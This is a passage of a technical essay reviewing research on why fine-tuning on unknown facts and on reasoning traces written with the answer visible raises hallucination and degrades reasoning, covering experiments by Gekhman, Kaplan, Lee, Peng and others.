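John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and the lead developer of ChatGPT, popularized the idea in a public lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023. The lecture is available as a video, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), and as a podcast episode, Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

According to a summary by the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman pictured a model's knowledge as a graph of facts from pretraining, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off the graph. If a training example gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of Star Wars and the graph already holds that fact, the model learns to give answers that are in the graph. If an example gives "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the graph lacks that fact, the model learns to give answers that are not in the graph.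 Schulman thought the same would happen when another model writes the data, and predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would hallucinate more.

Goldberg's essay *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), published that month, restated the argument and clarified one step. A model trained on an answer it doesn't know may memorise that answer, which does no harm, but if it generalises from the example, it learns to make answers up. This is how, Goldberg wrote, supervised training "teaches the model to lie". Reinforcement learning should discourage the habit, since invented answers are usually wrong and score badly. Goldberg also expected models trained on the outputs of GPT models to make the opposite mistake and decline questions that they could answer but the GPT models could not.

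None of this was evidence, and readers objected in the comments under the essay. One pointed out that fine-tuning all of a model's weights might add the missing fact to the graph, just as pretraining does. Another cited OpenAI's own InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote and in which supervised models hallucinated less than models that had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. (A third reader replied that this held only for the largest model.)

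### Measuring what a model knows

To test the conjecture, researchers need to know which facts a model lacks. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, estimated this by asking PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model with no instruction training, questions generated from Wikidata. They asked each question in ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question.

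| Category | Most probable answer | Random samples | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Right in all ten prompts | Not needed | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Right in some prompts | Not needed | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues then built fine-tuning sets of a fixed size and varied the share of Unknown facts. Every training answer was true. The test questions covered different facts, so the model had to answer them from what it learned in pretraining. Accuracy on these questions served as their proxy for hallucination.

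The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data (*epochs*), when the model had learned most of the known facts and only a few of the Unknown ones. If training stopped there, deleting the Unknown facts from the data made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, the model had learned all the facts, and training on sets with Unknown facts gave lower accuracy than training on the same sets without them. This gap grew in proportion to the share of Unknown facts.

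A simple regression on checkpoints from all the runs summarises the relationship:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ set size) − 8.3 × (Unknown facts learned ÷ set size)

The regression explains 86% of the variance in accuracy. If half the set is Unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points, and accuracy in that condition fell from 43.0% at the best checkpoint to 38.8% at the end. Learning Unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of question absent from training, with a smaller coefficient of −3.0. For example, learning where an obscure place is could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

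Most of the lost accuracy came from facts the model had known. When the training set contained only Unknown facts, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the best checkpoint to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered was then 61.8%, and longer training didn't lower it. But the model declined some questions it could have answered. At the best checkpoint, it answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% without the relabelling.

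These results come from one model giving short answers. Facts can also move out of the "Unknown" category without the model being trained on them. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, fine-tuned two models only on MaybeKnown facts and then sorted all the facts again. About 3% of the Unknown facts had become at least partly known in Qwen2-7B, and about 8% in LLaMA3-8B. Some of that is sampling noise, but Li and colleagues retested a model that had not been fine-tuned and concluded that fine-tuning caused much of the change. They suggest that a model can infer some missing facts from others once it uses its knowledge better.

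By definition, the student never answers questions about Unknown facts correctly, so none of its traces on those questions pass the filter. On-policy selection therefore removes Unknown facts without anyone having to identify them. Lucky guesses can still get through, and they are rare when the answer is the name of a village but common when the question has four options.

### Guessing on unfamiliar questions

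Gekhman and colleagues measured how much of its existing knowledge a model loses. Schulman's conjecture is at least as much about what a model does when it never knew the answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested that directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*.

Kang and colleagues hypothesized that a model can't easily fit the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, but can still lower its loss by learning what such answers tend to look like. The best it can do is one "blind guess", a single distribution of answers for all unfamiliar questions. Hossain and colleagues derived the same averaging for a writer's hidden information. Kang and colleagues then predicted that the model would use the blind guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

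Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two versions of a set of multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to the unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A to D. In the other, half were B and half were C. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the test questions became less familiar, each model's answers approached the distribution of letters in its unfamiliar training examples. With open questions, labelling the unfamiliar training examples "I don't know" made the model abstain more often as test questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels went to random examples, abstention no longer tracked familiarity.

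The same rule held in reinforcement learning, where the reward determined what the blind guess was. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when abstaining also scored −3 and abstained when abstaining scored 0.

Goldberg's case for reinforcement learning holds only if abstaining earns a higher reward than guessing. Under the usual RLVR reward it never does, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, and a guess is sometimes right. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites two studies in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to abstain, even on questions with no answer.

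### Why a model loses facts it knew

A habit of guessing shouldn't stop a model from giving an answer it knows, so the loss of known facts needs a different explanation. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on invented biographies. As the models learned facts about the people in the data, they also began to make confident false predictions about people they had never seen. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the models on biographies of new people, accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data reduced the final loss of accuracy but not the initial drop.

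The timing differs from Gekhman and colleagues' result, where the harm appeared late and only as the model learned the new facts. The difference may arise because Zucchet and colleagues' models had 44 million parameters and were trained only on biographies.

The model's *attention*, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens it reads from, hardly changed. The collapse also occurred in a toy network with no attention. This suggests that the damage is in the *feed-forward layers*, which process each position separately and seem to work like a lookup table of facts.

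In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (November 2025), Dang, Hu and colleagues reached a different conclusion from a controlled study. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major, and taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model about 2,000 of them through further pretraining. They kept 1,000 of those people for testing and used facts about the other 1,000 as the known facts in fine-tuning. The remaining 1,000 people, whom the model had never seen, supplied the unknown facts. They then replaced 5% to 100% of the fine-tuning facts of one type, such as majors, with unknown ones.

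Accuracy on that type fell slowly as the share of unknown facts rose, then sharply once most were unknown, and it fell by more than half when all were unknown. The share of unknown facts mattered more than their number, so even a small number did severe damage when Dang and colleagues also removed the known facts of that type. The model also attended less to the person's name as accuracy fell. Adding a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values reduced the forgetting.

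That penalty doesn't show where the damage occurs, because an attention layer's output also depends on the output of the feed-forward layers below it. In a more informative experiment, they trained on unknown facts and then finished with known ones, which made up 20% of the data. This brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on known facts, while training on the same data in shuffled order did much worse. The known facts helped even with types of fact they did not include. A model can't relearn facts it isn't shown, so much of the knowledge that seemed lost must still have been in the model, and fine-tuning had disrupted access to it.

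### The 2026 account and its repairs

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and tracked its accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was picking up the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When the training data left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable. Larger models showed the same pattern.

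They tested two repairs. The simpler one is to freeze the feed-forward layers and train only attention:

| What the training updates | Unknown facts learned | Held-out facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with no Unknown facts in the data | Not applicable | 95.8% |

When only the attention weights were trained, the model still learned the question format, but it could barely store new facts, so it didn't damage old ones. This fits the feed-forward explanation better than the attention one. Training only attention is no use to a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts.

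For that they used *self-distillation*. They trained on known facts for one epoch, froze a copy of the model, and continued on the full mixture with an extra term in the loss:

loss = next-token loss + λ × KL(frozen copy ‖ student)

The extra term penalises differences between the student's output probabilities and the frozen copy's. With this term, held-out accuracy fell by only about 2 points, and the student learned nearly as many of the Unknown facts. Both methods also worked on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-tuning set, where factual accuracy fell from its peak by 7.4 points with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

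To find out why the repairs work, Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations of the forgetting: the model learns a habit of answering without knowledge (Schulman's explanation), it runs out of storage, or new facts interfere with similar old ones. The researchers taught the model the countries of invented places, some with city-like names such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena) and others with codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million city-like names lowered its score on real places by up to 39 points, compared with at most 4 points for a million codes.

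If limited storage caused the forgetting, training on a million codes should have caused it too. A general habit of answering without knowledge should also have appeared in both cases, since the model had no basis for either kind of answer. Kaplan and colleagues also tested intermediate cases by replacing parts of the city-like names with code. Forgetting rose steadily with how closely the model's internal representation of the new name resembled those of real cities.

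Their explanation treats factual recall as a memory that pairs a vector for each subject, k, with an output vector for each answer, u. Learning one new fact changes the score of answer y for an old subject by roughly

η × ⟨u_y, u_new − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets are dot products, which measure how much two vectors point the same way. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the vectors for Bergadena and Milan overlap. These changes add up over many such facts, and the model forgets that Milan is in Italy when another country's score exceeds Italy's. A code's vector overlaps much less with Milan's, so it changes Milan's score much less.

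This also explains why self-distillation succeeded where a penalty on moving the weights failed. The harm consists of changes to the model's output scores, which the KL term restrains directly. A weight penalty penalizes harmful and harmless changes of the same size equally. The results from Zucchet and colleagues' toy network are consistent with this explanation, as is Dang and colleagues' finding that damage spread much more between tasks with similar wording than between tasks with similar meaning.

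I would not call Schulman's conjecture refuted, though.

Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions that the model used to get right, so their experiment can't show what the model does with questions it never knew the answer to. Kang and colleagues' results on those questions support Schulman. The model could also learn a habit of guessing only about names that look like cities, which would produce some of the same pattern. Fine-tuning on unknown facts probably teaches the model to guess when it doesn't know the answer and, as a separate effect, corrupts nearby facts that it knew.

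### Hallucination in reasoning models

Schulman made a prediction about models trained on the outputs of stronger models, and distilled reasoning models are a modern example. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared twelve reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on two sets of factual questions.

| Training for reasoning | Models | Change on TriviaQA (points) | Change on SimpleQA (points) |
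|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on traces, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +2.2 to +4.0 | +0.6 to +4.7 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 3 | −29.9 to −5.6 | −3.8 to +0.6 |
| Fine-tuning on traces alone, mostly distillation | 5 | −16.0 to +1.7 | −5.0 to +0.1 |

The distilled models did get worse on average, as Schulman would have expected, but the largest drop was in models trained by reinforcement learning alone. That is hard to reconcile with the proof that selection stays close to the starting model. Yao and colleagues suspect that unstable training caused the drop, because these models often got stuck repeating themselves. They also report a "think-answer mismatch", a failure of consistency in which the final answer doesn't match the trace before it. They attribute it to training by reinforcement learning alone, so in this case the evidence counts against selection.

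By contrast, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that models hallucinated far more on three benchmarks after either distillation or reinforcement learning. A manual check of 200 errors traced most of them to wrong reasoning steps.

Neither set of results tests the conjecture. The models were trained mostly on maths, logic and code, and nobody measured how many unknown facts the training data contained. The models also differ in their data, rewards and starting points. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 58 sources in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* and found no matched comparison in which a specific change both improved reasoning and made the model less factual.

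### How far the analogy with reasoning traces holds

In a trace, the counterpart of an unknown fact is a step that the student could not have derived, such as a blind guess. The habit of guessing seems to generalise well, because a student can learn to write "try 17" and then report success without memorising any particular trace. Stopping training early may therefore give less protection than it does with facts.

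Forgetting fits the case of rewritten reasoning less well. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, the harm came from storing new facts during training that ran for many more epochs than typical fine-tuning. A step like "17 works" applies to only one problem, so there is little reason for a student model to store it. If the model did store it, the interference account predicts that it would get worse at similar steps it could do before. That loss of competence would not by itself show that its answers depend less on its traces.

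A reasoning trace also lets the model do more computation. Writing more lines rarely helps a model name a film it has never come across, though it can help the model recall something it half knows. But whether the model can derive a step depends on how much of the working the trace includes, so a developer can sometimes fix a bad step by writing out more of the working. The student can often check a step, too.

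The most serious gap in this evidence is that a false trace can still be faithful. One of Dang and colleagues' training examples asks which field Darreus Hsiao's major belongs to. The trace states that the major is Dentistry, that Dentistry belongs to Medicine, and that the answer is Medicine. Suppose a student model trained on such traces is asked about someone it knows nothing about, writes that their major is Law, and correctly works out the field from that. Like the "try 17" trace, this one passes on reliance and consistency, and misleads only by presenting a guess as knowledge. It is just as possible for every sentence in a trace to be true and for the model to ignore them all. Yu and colleagues therefore separate factual accuracy from faithfulness, and point out that testing faithfulness requires intervening on the trace, whereas anyone with the right evidence can check a fact.

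Timing gives another reason for caution. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) tracks how often a model gives a right answer with a wrong trace during training. This mismatch appeared partway through training and disappeared late, whereas the harm from training on unknown facts grows as training continues. However, the model in that study could eventually learn to write the traces correctly, so training on steps a model cannot derive might have a different effect.

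No published experiment seems to have varied the share of underivable steps in training traces and then measured how much the model relies on its traces. Dang and colleagues came closest. Their reasoning tasks begin with a fact about a person, and they swapped in unknown people for one task at a time. Accuracy fell most on that task, and it fell more on direct factual questions than on the other reasoning tasks. But they replaced either all of a task's examples or none, and they measured accuracy and attention to the name, without testing reliance by cutting or altering the traces. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that accuracy declined steadily as the researchers introduced more errors into training traces, but a wrong step isn't the same as an underivable one, and the study also mainly measured final answers.

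The missing experiment looks feasible. Researchers could cut each teacher's trace just before a step, sample many continuations from the student, and label the step underivable if no continuation reaches it. They could then train the student on sets of equal size with different shares of underivable steps, and run Lanham and colleagues' cutting and corruption tests on new problems that the student can solve. The closest existing experiments use traces whose writer had seen the answer.

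## Controlled experiments in which the writer of the reasoning saw the answer

Developers have a practical reason to show a model the answer. A filter that keeps only correct traces throws away every problem the model can't solve, and those are the problems it most needs to learn from. Zelikman and colleagues tried to recover them with the self-taught reasoner method, STaR:

1. A pretrained model reads a few worked examples, then writes a trace and an answer for every training question.
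2. The developer keeps the traces that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the developer marks the right answer in the prompt and asks for a new trace. If the new trace reaches that answer, it joins the training set without the hint, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint".
4. The developer fine-tunes the original pretrained model on both kinds of trace, and the result writes the traces for the next round.

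With GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the hint step raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations. On GSM8K it made little difference (10.1% to 10.7%), perhaps because hinted traces covered only 0.5% of the training questions. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the hint, because the version with hints also trained on more questions. Zelikman and colleagues also found bad arguments among the traces with right answers. Commonly, the model wrote that the answer must have some property and that its chosen option had it, without giving a reason. They did not test whether hinted traces are worse to train on than unhinted ones.

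### The same problems with and without the answer

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, using Qwen3-8B, a model that already reasons well. One prompt contained only the problem, while the other also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They sampled two traces per problem under each prompt and kept the first correct one. They used only the 935 maths problems that the model had solved under both prompts, and fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the traces from each prompt with identical settings.

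| Test | After answer-blind traces | After answer-shown traces | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva (graduate science) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

The figures are averages over three training runs. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 on MATH-500 before fine-tuning, so training on the answer-blind traces barely changed its score, and nearly all of the gap is a loss caused by training on the traces whose writer saw the answer. There was no gap on the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, but it averaged 20 points on the two hardest. Filtering out traces with wrong answers can't prevent this loss, because every trace in both sets ended in the right answer.

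The answer-shown traces were also shorter, with a median of about 18,000 characters compared with 25,000 for the answer-blind traces. To rule out length as the cause, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its answer-shown counterpart, kept the correct answer at the end, and trained a student on the shortened traces. It scored 95.0. In the typical answer-blind trace, the answer first appears 59% of the way through, so the cuts probably removed more checking than derivation.

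The student trained on traces whose writer saw the answer did worse partly because it more often failed to finish. It gave no usable answer within about 32,000 tokens on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. But it was also 9.5 points worse on problems where both students finished. It had trained on shorter traces than the other student but wrote longer ones when solving problems itself. A writer who knows the answer doesn't have to search for it, so the student may have seen too few examples of a search that ends.

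### What in the traces does the damage

Lee and colleagues next kept the answer visible and changed only the instruction.

| Instruction to the writer, who sees the answer | Student's MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at this answer | 78.9 |
| Derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end | 90.7 |
| A neutral prompt labelled "final-check" | 93.7 |
| A neutral prompt labelled "out-of-band" | 94.3 |

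Letting the writer see the answer lowered the score by about one point, and asking the writer to work towards it caused most of the remaining drop. The effect of seeing the answer may be slightly larger, because the two neutral versions used a different memory setting, and an answer-blind control with that setting scored 96.2 in a single run.

This result refines the hidden-information argument. The loss a student can't remove depends on how much each token reveals about the answer, not on whether the writer had it. A writer who can solve the problem and ignores the answer key reveals almost nothing. However, the model had solved all 935 of these problems without help. A neutral prompt may work less well on problems the writer can't solve, which are the ones where STaR supplies the answer.

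To find the harmful traces, Lee and colleagues looked at where the correct answer first appears. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47% of answer-shown traces and 27% of answer-blind ones. They separated the answer-shown traces with an early answer from the rest and trained a student on each group. The student trained on the 438 early-answer traces scored 64.2, and the one trained on the other 497 scored 86.2. Students trained on the answer-blind traces for the same two groups of problems scored 94.0 and 94.8, so the problems themselves did not cause the lower scores. Over three runs, the early-answer traces lowered scores by 16.9 points more than the others did, after adjusting for the difference between the two groups of problems.

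In each of the 438 early traces, they then deleted the line that first stated the answer. That line typically made up 1.4% of the text. The score rose from 64.2 to 88.8, although this was a single run.

Lee and colleagues conclude that stating the answer early causes most of the harm. But in one of their own controls, the answer-blind traces for the same 438 problems also stated the answer in the first fifth 49% of the time, and training on them did no comparable damage. An early answer therefore seems to be harmful only when nothing before it produced it. In an answer-blind trace, an early answer comes from a quick derivation or a guess that the model goes on to check, whereas in an answer-shown trace it can come straight from the prompt, as when a writer who already knows that 17 is right writes "try 17."

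### What the student picks up

The tendency to state the answer early partly carried over to the student's own reasoning. On MATH-500, without being shown the answers, the student trained on answer-shown traces stated its final answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the student trained on answer-blind traces. The gap was 9.4 points on problems that both students and the original model solved. Some of the gap arises because the student trained on answer-shown traces writes longer traces, so the first fifth contains more text. When Lee and colleagues used a fixed number of characters instead, the gap shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

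This student's errors are more suggestive. Of the 62 wrong traces that Lee and colleagues could score, 74% stated the final answer early, compared with 45% of the student's correct traces. A student that states a number without grounds and then keeps it would produce this pattern. But they do not report the same figure for the other student's errors, so early answers may be common in wrong traces generally.

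None of this establishes whether the student's answer relies on its trace. Suppose the student writes "the answer is 17" near the start and then argues for it over several pages. Cutting the trace after that line would probably leave the answer at 17, which would suggest that the later pages don't affect the answer. Changing the line to "the answer is 23" might change the final answer, which would show that it relies heavily on the line. Lee and colleagues ran neither test and measured only accuracy, the position of the answer and the effect of editing the training traces.

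Lee and colleagues found no harm on two multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the student trained on traces whose writer saw the answer scored 40.2, and the other student scored 37.6. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the scores were 54.0 and 54.8. They infer that the harm is limited to tasks that require a derivation. That would fit STaR's gain on CommonsenseQA, but it doesn't fit the results of another experiment on GPQA-Diamond.

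### Who wrote the trace, against what the writer was told

Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on traces from two unrelated model families, which allows a direct comparison between authorship and sight of the answer. The scores are again for MATH-500:

| Writer of the traces | Answer-blind | Answer-shown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B itself | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron-8B | 94.0 | 79.2 |
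| GLM-Z1-9B | 93.0 | 82.8 |

Scores fell by one or two points when another model's answer-blind traces replaced the student's own, and by 10 to 16 points when any of the three writers was asked to work towards a known answer. This is evidence against distance from the student being the main source of harm, at least among these models. All three are similar in size and write long reasoning traces, so we can't infer much about a far larger teacher. The results for the other model families also come from single runs.

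A model could also get worse when trained on traces it wrote itself. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight models, each trained on its own traces. Answer-blind self-training raised DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model from 79.6 to 89.7, but it lowered DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model from 77.8 to 65.8, even though the method should keep a model close to where it started. The drop comes from a single run, and they do not explain it. One possibility is that the theory assumes unlimited samples from the filtered distribution, which a fixed set of a few hundred may approximate poorly.

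For the same Llama model, showing the answer lowered the score by only another 1.2 points. This was also the only model that did not state the answer earlier when the answer was visible. Across the eight models, the rise in early answers had a correlation of 0.96 with the extra loss from answer-shown traces. For Llama-Nemotron-8B, Lee and colleagues predicted a loss of 17.4 points before training and observed 17.6. They excluded a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because its accuracy fell below 5% after either kind of training. The correlation rests on few models, but the check takes little compute, and a developer could run it on a prospective writer before training anything.

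### Telling the writer to hide the answer

A developer who has to show the answer might simply ask the writer not to reveal it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tested this on chat requests. The "answer" here was a complete reply, and a model had to write reasoning that could have led to it. They measured a trace's dependence on the reply in three ways:

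- *Lexical anchoring* is the share of the reply's content words that appear in the trace, leaving out words already in the request and giving rare words more weight.
- *Trajectory anchoring* is the model's uncertainty about the next token without the reply, minus its uncertainty with the reply, averaged over the trace. (Uncertainty here means entropy.)
- *Probabilistic anchoring* is the fraction of the reply's improbability that the trace removes. If the reply costs 2 bits per token given only the request, and 1.2 bits given the request and the trace, the score is 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.4.

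Trajectory anchoring is the closest to the theory, since it approximates the quantity that Hossain and colleagues derived.

| Instruction to the writer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

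Peng and colleagues normalised the scores against reference texts. Asking the writer to hide the reply slightly reduced the overlap in words but made the choice of each token depend more on the reply. They compare this to people told not to think of a white bear, who have to keep the bear in mind to avoid it. Similarly, a writer can only avoid leaking a reply by keeping track of what it contains. The analogy is plausible, but they did not measure the monitoring that is supposed to cause the increased dependence.

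Differences between the tasks probably explain why this finding seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' result. Their derive-first prompt also delayed the answer, and it recovered 11.8 of the 16.2 lost points. Qwen3-8B could solve their problems by itself, so it could follow an instruction to derive the answer from scratch. Nobody can derive the exact wording of a long chat reply from the request, so the writer of the reasoning has to keep consulting the reply.

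In Peng and colleagues' alternative, the writer first drafts a skeleton to follow, which is a list of steps labelled by function (such as plan, infer, evaluate or backtrack), each with a short description that contains no results. For example, the writer should write "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". It then writes the full trace from the skeleton. The writer can see the reply throughout, but all three anchoring scores fell. Because writers sometimes skipped labels or leaked results, Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned a writer to use the format reliably.

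They then trained students on 100,000 requests. Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended chat, after training on ordinary answer-shown traces, 56.3 after training on skeleton-guided ones, and 59.5 when the fine-tuned skeleton writer was used. On MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, the stronger instruction to hide the reply lowered the score from 38.2 to 33.0, while the fine-tuned skeleton writer raised it to 41.2.

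Performance on hard maths and science fell after every version:

| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 70.0 | 58.1 |
| Ordinary answer-shown traces | 33.3 | 49.5 |
| Skeleton-guided traces | 40.0 | 53.2 |
| Skeleton-guided traces from the fine-tuned writer | 44.2 | 56.6 |

The drop from 70.0 to 33.3 on AIME may not be due only to showing the writer the answer. The training requests contained little competition maths, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, and no student was trained on answer-blind traces for the same requests. In a smaller set that does include this comparison, students scored 44.0 on ArenaHard with ordinary answer-shown traces and 45.2 with traces written without the reply, so most of the AIME loss could come from the subject matter. The difference between the ordinary and skeleton-guided rows is better evidence that dependence on the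 answer matters.

These figures also make Lee and colleagues' null result on GPQA-Diamond less convincing. Qwen3-8B scored 41.9 before fine-tuning in their test, compared with 58.1 here. Their setup may have given the model little chance to use a trace, in which case damage to its traces would hardly show in the results.

### The loss of hesitation

A writer who knows the answer has no reason to express uncertainty. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted ten words that mark uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", in reasoning traces from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model. Without seeing a solution, the model used these words about 14 times per 1,000 tokens. When it could see a full solution, including its reasoning, it used them about 5 times per 1,000 tokens, and its traces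 were a seventh as long.

When Kim and colleagues removed the long reasoning from the prompt but kept the solution's final write-up, the traces returned to nearly their original length and hesitancy. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' results with neutral prompts. Seeing the answer changes the writing much less than having finished reasoning to copy.

They fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct traces of each kind. Its MATH-500 score was 92.2 before training, 90.9 after training on the unaided traces and 65.5 after training on the solution-guided ones. On AIME 2024 the scores were 54.8, 51.0 and 20.2. The direction of the effect matches Lee and colleagues' result in another model, but the solution-guided traces were about 2,000 tokens long and the unaided ones about 12,000, and the experiment did not control for length.

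Other experiments removed the hesitation without supplying a solution. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), an earlier paper, reports that fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800 of its own traces, written with expressions of uncertainty suppressed, lowered its AIME 2024 score from 50.0 to 30.0. Kim and colleagues also penalised the ten words during reinforcement learning, which lowered accuracy too, though by less than training with a solution did. So some of the harm from answer-shown traces may come from their lack of hesitation. A model that has stopped writing "wait" may miss mistakes it would otherwise have noticed, and it will state its guesses as if it had established them.

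### When the teacher sees the answer and only scores

In on-policy self-distillation, the informed copy of the model writes nothing for the student to imitate, so harm can only come through its scores.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five models that reason at length in this way, with a full solution shown to the teacher. Average accuracy on three maths competitions fell in all five, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. Their best control used a larger teacher with and without the solution, and Qwen3-1.7B as the student:

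| Teacher | Student's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, sees only the problem | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, also sees a solution | 35.0 |
| Copy of the student, also sees a solution | 30.8 |

In the second and third rows, the student writes the text and the same model scores it, and only the teacher's information differs. Giving the teacher the solution turned a gain of 2 points into a loss of about 2. This may be because the informed teacher penalised words such as "wait" at points where the student reconsidered, while the uninformed teacher favoured them. Students of informed teachers later wrote fewer checks and corrections, even after adjusting for length. The harm appeared when the models had room for long traces. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did about as well as the originals or better.

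Kaur and colleagues found that showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing it the full solution. This contradicts *One Symptom, Three Levers*, which ranks the bare answer as the riskiest. Kaur and colleagues' result is less surprising, because a full solution lets the teacher anticipate many more of the student's tokens.

Other work suggests that the answer often matters very little in this setting. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, gave the teacher different kinds of reference for the same problems, and also trained with no reference. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote short direct answers, which the teacher scored in its reasoning mode. When tested with reasoning switched on, the student had gained 1.8 points after training with no reference, 1.7 with another problem's answer, 2.4 with the right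 answer and 3.1 with a polished solution. Most of the gain therefore came from the teacher's reasoning mode. Even the polished solution's advantage was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

When the student was trained on long reasoning traces instead, the same references came with losses, as Kaur and colleagues would predict. But the length of the traces and the share of each trace that the teacher scored also changed. When Zhang and colleagues relaxed the training pressure on words that signal reconsideration, the student's use of them barely changed. This is evidence against the simplest version of the hesitation account, in which the student drops these words because the teacher gives them low scores.

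Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, likewise found that removing the solution changed little when the teacher reasoned and the student answered directly (55.4 without it, 56.2 with it). When both reasoned at length, accuracy fell from 53.5 to 50.7. They conclude that the teacher's scores depend on its whole prompt, not only on the solution. Some of the harm may therefore come from putting the teacher in an unfamiliar context. Like the fine-tuning experiments, these studies measure accuracy and wording, and none of the reported tests alters a student's trace to see whether the student's answer changes.

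### Using hints on problems the writer cannot solve

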